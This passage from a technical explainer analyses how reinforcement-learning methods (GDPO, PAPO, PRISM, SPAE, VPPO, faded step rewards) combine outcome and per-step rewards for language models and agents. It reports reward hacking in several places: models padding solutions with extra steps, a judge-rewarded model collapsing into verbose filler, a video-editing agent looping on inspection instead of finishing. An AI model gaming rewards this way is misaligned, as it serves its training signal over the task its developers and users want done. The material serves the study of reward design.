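Ichihara's team instead normalised each reward within the group before adding them, which gives uncorrelated rewards equal influence. When GPT-4o-mini judged the translations, those from the model trained this way beat the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the model trained on the summed reward.

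In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) add a third step, normalising the combined advantages across the whole training batch. They argue that summing rewards before normalising them loses information. Suppose one of two attempts in a group meets neither of two goals. If the rewards are summed first, the other attempt gets the same advantage whether it meets one goal or both. If each reward is normalised separately, its advantage is twice as large when it meets both. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that normalising after summing can't distinguish between combinations of rewards with the same weighted sum.

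The NVIDIA team tested GDPO on several tasks. When trained to call software tools, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It formatted 80.7% of its calls correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. In mathematics, one reward was for correct answers and the other for staying under 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% on AIME with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO.

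However, with both methods, the 1.5-billion-parameter model initially learned the easier reward at the expense of accuracy. Within about 100 updates it earned almost the full length reward, while its accuracy fell. In a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With this condition and GDPO, the larger model scored 57.7% on AIME, compared with 53.1% without the condition and 55.4% before training, but it exceeded the length limit in 12.3% of its answers instead of 0.2%.

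Separate normalisation can make step inflation worse. The earlier maze group with an outcome reward of 1,000 contained two short successes, one long success and one failure that collected two step rewards.

| Attempt | Advantage of the summed reward | Outcome advantage | Step advantage | Separate advantages added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short success (two attempts) | +0.57 | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
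| Long success | +0.59 | +0.58 | +1.73 | +2.31 |
| Failure | −1.73 | +0.58 − 2.31 = −1.73 | −0.58 | −2.31 |

With the summed reward, the large outcome reward almost hid the difference between the routes. Normalising the two rewards separately cancels the outcome reward's size, so training then reinforces only the long route. A designer can give the step advantage a smaller weight after normalisation, but that advantage will still favour the attempt with the most rewarded steps. Separate normalisation balances the two rewards but does not fix a step reward that grows with length.

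A good solution tends to have both high step grades and a correct answer, so the two rewards are often correlated. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts for such correlations. When applied on top of GDPO, it multiplies all advantages in a batch by the same factor, which changes the size of the update but not which attempts training favors.

### PAPO: comparing quality only among correct answers

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu et al., 2026) avoids accumulating per-step rewards by giving each response a single quality score. A language model reads the whole solution alongside a reference solution and gives 0 for fatally flawed reasoning, 0.5 for minor problems and 1 for fully correct reasoning. Adding steps can't raise the score above 1. The paper calls this a process reward, but the score doesn't show which steps were good or bad.

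PAPO computes the outcome advantage over all attempts in the group, as in GRPO. It then normalises the quality scores among the correct attempts only and adds the two:

A = A_out + A_quality

Wrong answers get a quality advantage of 0, as does a correct answer with no other correct answer to compare it with.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with several versions of the reward and tested it on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems.

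| Training signal | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 46.3% |
| Quality score only | 44.0%, later 2.4% |
| Outcome reward × quality score, normalised once | 46.7% |
| Separate advantages, quality normalised over all attempts | 49.6% |
| PAPO | 51.3% |

The collapse to 2.4% happened when the quality score replaced the outcome reward, so it doesn't show what happens when the two are added. Accuracy rose normally for 300 updates. Then the answers grew much longer, because the judge gave verbose answers higher scores. After update 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 updates, while the average quality score reached its maximum of 1. By then the model was writing memorized filler unrelated to the question.

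Multiplying the two rewards prevented this collapse, because a wrong answer always scored 0, but it barely improved on using the outcome reward alone. Separate normalisation accounted for most of PAPO's gain, and comparing only correct answers added another 1.7 points. Tan's team repeated the main comparison with five models on six benchmarks, and PAPO did better in 28 of the 30 cases. The tests covered mathematics, science questions and short programs, but not agents that use tools or act over many turns.

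PAPO can also discourage correct answers. In a group of four with two flawless solutions, one correct solution with a minor problem and one wrong answer, the correct but flawed solution gets an outcome advantage of +0.58 and a quality advantage of −1.41. The total is −0.84, so training makes that solution less likely, though the wrong answer gets an even lower total of −1.73.

In larger groups, a correct answer can get a lower total advantage than a wrong one. If eight of 16 attempts are correct and only one of those eight has a minor problem, that attempt's total advantage is 1 − 2.65 = −1.65, while each wrong answer gets −1. The team used groups of eight, where a correct answer always gets a higher total advantage than a wrong one under these formulas. Larger groups would need a smaller weight on the quality advantage.

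### When every attempt succeeds

If all attempts in a group are correct, the outcome advantage is zero and the quality score alone determines what training reinforces. Tan and colleagues count this as a strength. With the outcome reward only, the share of attempts from which the model learned nothing rose from about 40% to 69% during training, because more and more groups were entirely correct. PAPO kept that share at about 44%.

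The benefit depends on what the score measures. When the team replaced the quality score with a reward for length, still comparing only correct answers, accuracy reached 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%. When they normalised the length reward over all attempts, accuracy fell to 1.7%. Restricting the comparison to correct answers therefore slowed the damage from a bad score but did not prevent it. Comparing correct attempts only with each other does not reveal that the model is becoming wordy, and wordiness may later lead to more wrong answers.

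Even a good judge's mistakes can have a large effect in groups where every answer is correct. The paper's judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 94.6% of correct answers. If its disagreements are independent, about 36% of all-correct groups of eight contain at least one disagreement. If one answer's score differs from the score shared by the other seven, its advantage is +2.65 or −2.65. Random mistakes average out over many groups, but a consistent preference for a certain style would not.

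PAPO's answers also grew longer, to about 4,600 tokens, while accuracy rose. Some of the added text was probably useful, because 47.7% of PAPO's answers to problems that both models solved contained explicit checks, compared with 22.7% for the model trained on outcomes. But the quality score does not penalize unnecessary steps.

Replacing the quality score with a sum of step grades would bring back the original problem. In a group of successful maze attempts, half short and half long, the short ones would again get −1 and the long ones +1.

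Other methods have the same weakness in groups with equal outcomes. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the average process score of the wrong answers from each wrong answer's score, so that wrong answers can't gain as a group by sounding fluent. But when all attempts succeed or all fail, the process scores alone determine the update.

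*PRPO* (2026) argues that even perfect step scores are unsafe on their own if training compares them with an average, because the early steps that lead to a good one may score below average and become less likely. It therefore shifts the step advantages by the outcome advantage. This gives no protection when all attempts in a group have the same outcome, because the shift is then zero.

### Separate value estimates and separate policies

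The two value heads in Burda's experiment became useful once the rewards had different discount factors. The best agents used 0.999 for the game's points and 0.99 for the exploration bonus, so points 500 steps away keep 61% of their value, while a bonus at the same distance keeps less than 1%. Raising the discount factor for points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the results, but raising it for the bonus as well made them worse.

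Separate heads also let the two rewards end at different times. The team stopped counting future points at game over but let the bonus continue into the next game. If game over also ended the bonus, the agent might avoid risky places that were worth exploring. If the points carried over, the agent could collect easy points near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

The resulting agent averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for PPO without the bonus and 4,753 for the average human player. But once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. It still earned a bonus for unusual situations, and a shorter horizon did not stop it from pursuing a bonus it could reach soon.

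*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) separates the value estimates further. Each head learns the best possible return for its own reward, and the agent picks the action with the highest sum. The additivity rule doesn't apply because each head's estimate is calculated as if the agent will later maximize that head's reward alone.

This can lead to bad choices when the rewards conflict. For example, an agent can either take an exit worth 10 or enter a corridor that ends in two doors, only one of which it can open. Each door is worth 6 under a different reward. Each head values the corridor at 6, so the sum is 12 and the agent enters, although it can collect only 6 there.

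One way to keep the two rewards separate is to train a second policy on the outcome reward alone. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) do this in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*. They train one policy on the sum of both rewards and use it only to collect experience. They then train a second policy on that experience using only the task's own reward, and keep the second policy. In the maze, the second policy would have no reason to wander through every door, even though the first could do so.

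Some versions needed up to about 40% fewer interactions than ordinary training with a bonus, and they were less sensitive to the size of the bonus. The main difficulty is that the second policy learns from actions it did not choose. A common correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action, but this ratio can become extremely large when the policies differ. Training was unstable on several tasks, and limiting the difference between the policies helped. But if the exploring agent has settled on the long route, its experience contains little about the short one.

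Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, bring separate policies to language models. They object that GDPO still merges the rewards before each update, only at a later stage. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and another that learns what bad answers look like. All of them share one network and differ in a short learned prefix. To choose the next token, PRISM combines their logits, the scores a network gives to each possible token before turning them into probabilities:

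z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … − βz_bad

The weights α and β can change after training, so a user can adjust the balance between goals without retraining.

On science questions with rewards for correct answers and correct format, PRISM's overall score was 17.8 points above the best alternative for one model, 8.0 points for another and 0.6 for a third. Most of the 17.8-point lead came from formatting. On the harder of the two benchmarks, that model followed the format in 81.3% of its answers with PRISM and 26.3% with GDPO, while its accuracy was 33.0% with PRISM and 28.4% with GDPO.

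Liang's experiments did not include rewards that accumulate over steps. A policy trained on such a reward would still learn to take the long route, and mixing it in would make the combined policy somewhat more likely to do the same. If the outcome policy gives both routes equal probability and the step policy's logit for the long route is 3 points higher, an equal mixture of their logits, without the bad-answer policy, takes the long route 82% of the time. Setting the step policy's weight to zero after training would remove its direct influence, but training on the step reward would still have changed the shared network.

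## When should the grading of steps stop?

A designer can also keep a single policy and stop rewarding steps at some point. Within an attempt, the rewards can end after a fixed number of steps, once the agent has solved the task, or at its first mistake. They can also end permanently partway through training. The table applies the first three rules to the two-route example, without discounting.

| When step rewards stop | Short route | Long route | Better route |
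|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14 | 22 | long |
| After 2 rewarded steps | 14 | 14 | neither |
| After 4 rewarded steps | 14 | 18 | long |
| Once the agent has solved the task | 14 | 22 | long |
| At the first mistake | 14 | 22 | long |
| At the first mistake, with step rewards for failed attempts only | 10 | 10 | neither |

Stopping the grading at the solution doesn't discourage the detour, because the agent solves the maze only with its last move. Stopping at the first mistake doesn't help either, because every key and door on the long route is a correct step. Both rules affect only the steps that come after the solution or an error.

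### A cap on the number of rewarded steps

If an agent earns b for each of its first K rewarded steps and nothing for later ones, a successful route with n such steps returns

B + b · min(n, K)

A cap of K rewarded steps removes the incentive to take detours only if the shortest successful route has at least K rewarded steps. That route then earns the maximum, so a detour can't add anything. If the shortest route has fewer, any route with more rewarded steps earns more. Doors that stay open act as a natural cap, because each can be opened only once, but that cap is too high if some of the doors are off the shortest route.

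A cap that is too high still limits the damage. A detour of any length gains at most b · (K − n_short), which is 4 points for a cap of 4. With that cap, the short route is better if the penalty per step is more than a third of a point, rather than the two thirds needed without a cap. A cap also ends loops, since an agent that could lock and reopen a door would earn nothing after the first K times. With γ = 0.9 and a cap of 2, the short route returns 5.94 and the long one 3.69, whereas without the cap the long route returns slightly more.

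Group normalisation cancels part of this benefit. With a cap of 4, two short and two long successes return 14, 14, 18 and 18. Their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as without a cap.

The right cap also differs from problem to problem. If an easy problem needs 3 correct lines and a hard one needs 30, a cap of 3 leaves 27 lines of the hard solution without step rewards, and a cap of 30 lets the model earn rewards for padding the easy solution with 27 more lines. A designer could set the cap K for each group of attempts to the number of rewarded steps in the shortest successful attempt, so that longer attempts couldn't earn more. But a language model could still use up the cap by restating the problem, leaving no step rewards for the difficult part.

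### Once the model has the answer

Language models often keep writing after they have solved a problem. In an example from *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model found the correct answer, 540, after 1,962 tokens. It then spent 4,172 tokens on checks, got about 554.82 from a second method, and answered 555.

Their training method, SPAE, estimates after every step whether the model has reached the answer. The training program interrupts the solution, asks for a final answer immediately, and samples five short replies. It discards them afterwards, so they don't affect the rest of the solution. They provide two numbers between 0 and 1. Conf measures how certain the model is, based on how concentrated its token probabilities are, and Acc is the average probability it gives to the tokens of the known correct answer. The score of the step is

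Φ = 1.5 · Acc · Conf + 0.5 · Acc − Conf

SPAE's score Φ is near 0 while the model is unsure, 1 when it is certain and right, and −1 when it is certain and wrong. SPAE treats the problem as solved once Φ exceeds 0.9 and counts all text in later steps as checking.

To test this threshold, the team had a much larger model find the sentence where each solution first established the correct answer. SPAE and the larger model picked the same step in 86.0% of cases. SPAE's pick was too early in 10.5% of cases and too late in 3.5%.

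During training, the advantage of step k is

Aₖ = (R − mean(R)) · fₖ + 0.5 · gₖ

fₖ = 1 − 0.5 · (1 − e^(−Cₖ))

R is the outcome reward, the mean is over the group, and Cₖ is the number of earlier steps with a score above 0.9. The factor fₖ is 1 until the model has the answer, then 0.68, 0.57 and 0.52 for the next three steps if the score stays high, and it never falls below 0.5. This decline is rapid at first and then slow, although the paper describes it the other way round.

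The factor reduces credit instead of deducting reward. Checking steps in a correct solution still get at least half the credit of the steps that solved the problem. When a solution reaches the right answer and then abandons it, the outcome term is negative, so the factor also halves the blame for the steps that led away from the answer.

The second term, gₖ, partly corrects this. It takes the change in Φ at each step, rescales the changes in the batch to run from 0 to 1, applies the exponential function, and subtracts the batch average. A step that abandons a correct answer therefore gets negative credit, and so does an idle step if the average step makes some progress.

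With the exponential, gains and losses no longer cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. If the changes in a batch run from −1 to +1, a rise of 0.8 followed by a fall of 0.8 earns 0.27 more than two steps with no change. In principle this rewards a model for wavering, though the trained models abandoned correct answers less often.

The team trained three models on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table compares SPAE with DAPO, a refined version of GRPO that uses only the outcome reward. The figures are averages over six benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

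| Model | Accuracy, DAPO | Accuracy, SPAE | Length, DAPO | Length, SPAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.7% | 63.9% | 8,213 tokens | 6,825 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.1% | 60.2% | 9,799 tokens | 8,019 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 70.8% | 7,746 tokens | 7,250 tokens |

Solutions were 6% to 18% shorter, and accuracy was slightly higher. On AIME problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved, it used 614 tokens for checking, down from 1,511 before training, whereas training with DAPO raised the number to 1,787. The share of wrong attempts that had reached the right answer earlier fell from 8.1% to 2.7%.

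The factor fₖ, which reduces credit after the solution, made the text shorter. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model was just as accurate (64.0%) but wrote 692 more tokens per solution. The gain in accuracy came from gₖ, the credit for progress. Without gₖ, solutions stayed short but accuracy fell to 62.5%.

Stopping abruptly, by removing all outcome credit after the model had reached the answer, worked less well. Accuracy was 62.7%, so some checking seems useful. LC-R1, a method that rewards compression directly, cut checking to 299 tokens but also shortened the solving phase. Its accuracy was 57.6%, below the original model's 61.1%. Wu and colleagues tested LC-R1's published model instead of training it under the same conditions, so that comparison is less exact.

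SPAE needs the correct answer to every training problem, and the team tested it only on models that already write long, structured solutions. The interruptions added 449 tokens per solution during training, fewer than the shorter solutions saved.

### At the first mistake

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM using labels only up to the first incorrect step. They did this partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple. For a correct solution, both kinds of label give the same information, that every step is correct. For a wrong one, both show that there is a mistake, and step labels add only its location. Labels for later steps would have given step grading a further advantage. Stopping at the first mistake also kept the labeling work similar for both kinds of label, because without an answer key, a person who judges whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake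 anyway.

Neither reason has to do with reward hacking. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same stopping point to reinforcement learning. Its method, VPPO, uses a PRM only to find the first mistake in a failed solution, then rewards the steps before it and penalises the rest.

The Tencent-led team first examined how much of a failed solution is worth keeping. In a sample of 3,000 failed solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and these correct openings made up 34% of the steps on average. The team then had a model continue from such openings on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. The model solved eight problems from at least one opening that it had failed in all 32 ordinary attempts, and it failed one problem from every opening that it had solved in an ordinary attempt. The comparison favors the openings because the model continued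 from each one 32 times, which can add up to hundreds of attempts per problem.

VPPO's reward has three cases:

- A correct solution earns 1 at its last token.
- A failed solution earns α = 0.5 at the end of its rewarded opening.
- A failed solution in which the PRM finds no mistake earns nothing.

Each token gets credit for the reward that comes at or after it, minus the group's average. The table shows the advantages in an example group of four where the rewarded opening makes up 40% of every failed solution.

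| Successes in the group | Correct solution | Opening of a failed solution | Rest of the failed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 1 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| 2 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The method provides a training signal even when every attempt fails. When many attempts succeed, the correct opening of a failed attempt gets a negative advantage, though a smaller one than the text after the mistake. Raising the opening's negative advantage to zero improved results for a model already trained to follow instructions.

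When Liu and colleagues rewarded the whole opening, the number of steps rose sharply, even though the reward for an opening doesn't grow with its number of steps. A failed solution with twenty easy steps before the mistake gets the same 0.5 as one with two. In one example, the model took 26 steps to solve a problem about two linear functions, and the first step only repeated the functions given in the question. A model trained with a later version of the reward solved it in four.

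The cause is that training credits a step only with rewards that come at its end or later. Suppose a model has written one correct step, and its next serious step has a 20% chance of leading to the right answer and otherwise contains the first mistake. If the model attempts that step now, the expected reward from this point on is 0.2, because after a failure the 0.5 goes to the step it has already written. If it writes an easy correct step first, the 0.5 goes to the easy step instead, and the expected reward from this point on rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The attempt as a whole is worth 0.6 in both cases, but training reinforces the easy step for a reward that would otherwise have gone to the earlier one. The paper's explanation, which is compatible with this one, is that splitting a large flawed step into small ones turns much of its text into correct steps, so more tokens count as part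 of the opening.

To fix this, the team leaves the end of the opening unrewarded, over a length equal to that of the problem text. A short easy step just before the mistake falls into this buffer and gets no credit. With the buffer, the number of steps stayed much lower, and average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 34.4% to 35.4%. However, a longer run of easy steps still extends beyond the buffer. An opening shorter than the buffer also gets no reward, so padding it past that length raises the total reward from 0 to 0.5. The team calls for a more principled solution.

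These are the average accuracies with the buffer. VPPO doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, and GRPO also improves without this division, so the middle column is the fairer comparison.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 43.3% | 44.8% |

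The gains over that column are 1.0 to 1.5 points, and for the 8-billion-parameter model about three quarters of the gain comes from a single contest. Still, VPPO did better on all three models, while a combined reward of 80% average step score and 20% outcome reward did worse than ordinary GRPO on all three. Accuracy was nearly the same for values of the weight α from 0.3 to 0.7. But with α = 0.9, when a failed attempt with a good opening gets almost as much reward as a successful one, the smallest base model's accuracy fell to 33.0%.

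The method depends on the PRM finding the first mistake. On a benchmark of failed solutions with known first errors, the PRM picked the right step in 63.2% of cases, an earlier one in 25.0% and a later one in 7.3%, and found no mistake in the rest. Picking a later step rewards wrong steps, while picking an earlier one does limited harm because the correct steps after it are penalised much as they would be under the outcome reward alone.

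A theorem in the paper suggests that the benefit could be much larger on hard problems. It covers solutions of H steps with two choices at each step and only one correct path. Learning from outcomes alone takes on the order of 2^H / H attempts, while VPPO takes about H, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 steps, that is roughly 52,000 attempts compared with 20, also ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes that the grader always recognises the first wrong choice.

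In the maze, VPPO would give both routes a reward of 10, because successful attempts earn no step rewards. It therefore avoids a weakness of methods that use step scores to rank attempts when all of them succeed.

### Partway through training

Step rewards are most useful early in training, when an agent rarely succeeds. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested whether it is better to keep step rewards throughout training or fade them out. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit movie trailers with software tools, for 50 updates on 716 tasks. Three kinds of task were fairly short and involved selecting, ordering or trimming shots. The fourth, Fine Cut, required a finished video with dialogue, music and transitions. They evaluated each model four times on 81 tasks from films it had not seen.

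A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged every turn as +1, 0 or −1. Training compared each turn's score with the scores at the same turn number in other attempts, multiplied the result by a weight λ, and added it to the outcome advantage. In one run λ stayed at 0.5. In another it stayed at 0.5 until update 20 and then fell to zero by update 30, following

λ = 0.5 · [1 − (u − 20)/10]³

where u is the number of the update. Most of the decline comes early, and at update 25 λ is only 0.0625.

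| Training | Three shorter tasks | Fine Cut | All tasks | Turns per attempt | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.388 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| Step rewards, fixed weight | about 0.41 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
| Step rewards, faded out | 0.568 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 56.9 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight on the step rewards, the agent looked at more images, reasoned longer and corrected itself more often, but it frequently ran out of its budget of turns and text before delivering a result. It made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 under the outcome reward alone. After update 30, the step rewards kept rising while the outcome reward fell.

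This happened even though each turn got credit only for its own score. The judging rules may explain why. New information relevant to the task earned +1, while routine file operations earned 0, and a valid output file earned nothing by itself. On the three shorter tasks, finishing meant writing a small file, so looking at the footage again probably scored higher than finishing.

Fading out the step rewards prevented most of this. Nearly all of the gain over the outcome reward alone came from Fine Cut. On the three shorter tasks, two scores were slightly lower and one was higher. Fine Cut also had the most mixed attempts. Before training, the judge rated 36% of its turns as harmful, compared with 9% to 12% on the other tasks. Grading turns separately is more useful when an attempt mixes good and bad ones.

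The evidence comes from one training run per method, and Zhao and colleagues chose the fading period after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong. Another Gemini model assigned the entire Fine Cut score, so it may share some preferences with the judge that graded the turns.

Some of the habits persisted after the step rewards ended. Twenty updates later, the agent still used more turns than the one trained only on outcomes and ran out of budget more often. The problem can be more extreme in the maze. If the agent always takes the long route by the time the step rewards end, it has no incentive to switch back to the short one, because both routes return 10 without a discount. A discount would make the short route better, but the agent can learn this only if it still tries that route occasionally. The step rewards therefore have to start fading before the policy settles.

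The reduction of step rewards can also begin too early. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) compares several schedules for the additional rewards of a model that answers questions using retrieved documents. Reducing their weight linearly did worst, lowering the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 2.35 points, which the paper attributes to the rewards fading too soon.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, fade the influence of step rewards without ever adding them to the original reward. Their agent learns one set of Q-values from the task's own reward and a second set from the advice. It chooses the action with the highest

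Q_task(s, a) + ξ · Q_advice(s, a)

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the agent acts only on its estimates for the task. Any advice can therefore shape early behavior without changing the final policy, as long as the agent keeps exploring and learning after the advice has gone.

The agent found the best route in a two-by-two grid even when the advice rewarded it for moving away from the goal. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice, both in this grid and in two larger tasks. But the best fading speed depended on the quality of the advice. In the small grid, C = 5 worked best for bad advice and C = 50 for good advice. Behboudian and colleagues found these values by trying several, and a designer who doesn't know how good the step rewards are would have to do the same.

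### Stopping training altogether

Fading removes the per-step rewards and lets training continue on the outcome reward, whereas early stopping ends training altogether before further optimisation does harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests an algorithm that chooses cautiously when to stop. Because it tends to stop too soon, it loses some true reward in runs that would have kept improving. The more that further training on the proxy reward would have lowered the true reward, the more early stopping can help.

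In the video-editing experiment, stopping the fixed-weight run around update 30 would have avoided the later decline but given up the remaining 20 updates, which the other run used to train on outcomes alone. In Zhai's maze, stopping early would have helped a little when the outcome reward was 10, because those agents became slower with further training. When the outcome reward was 1,000, stopping early would have ended training before most agents found the short route.
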